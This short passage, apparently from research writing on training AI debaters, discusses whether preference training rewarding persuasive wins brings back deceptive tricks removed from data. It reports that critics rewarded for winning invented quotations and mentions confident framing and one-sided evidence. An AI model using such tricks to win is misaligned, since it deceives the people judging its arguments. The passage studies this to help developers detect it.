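Whether later training brings back a trick that was cleaned out of the data depends partly on how rarely the model still uses it. Bhalla and colleagues had to train some of the habits they studied into the model by imitation first, because preference training can hardly teach a habit that a model almost never shows. Cleaning may therefore work well against an unusual trick. Confident framing and one-sided evidence are probably too common in web text to become that rare, and critics rewarded for winning have invented quotations without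 any human debates to imitate. A developer who rewards winning therefore has to check for tricks again after that training, even if the speeches were clean.
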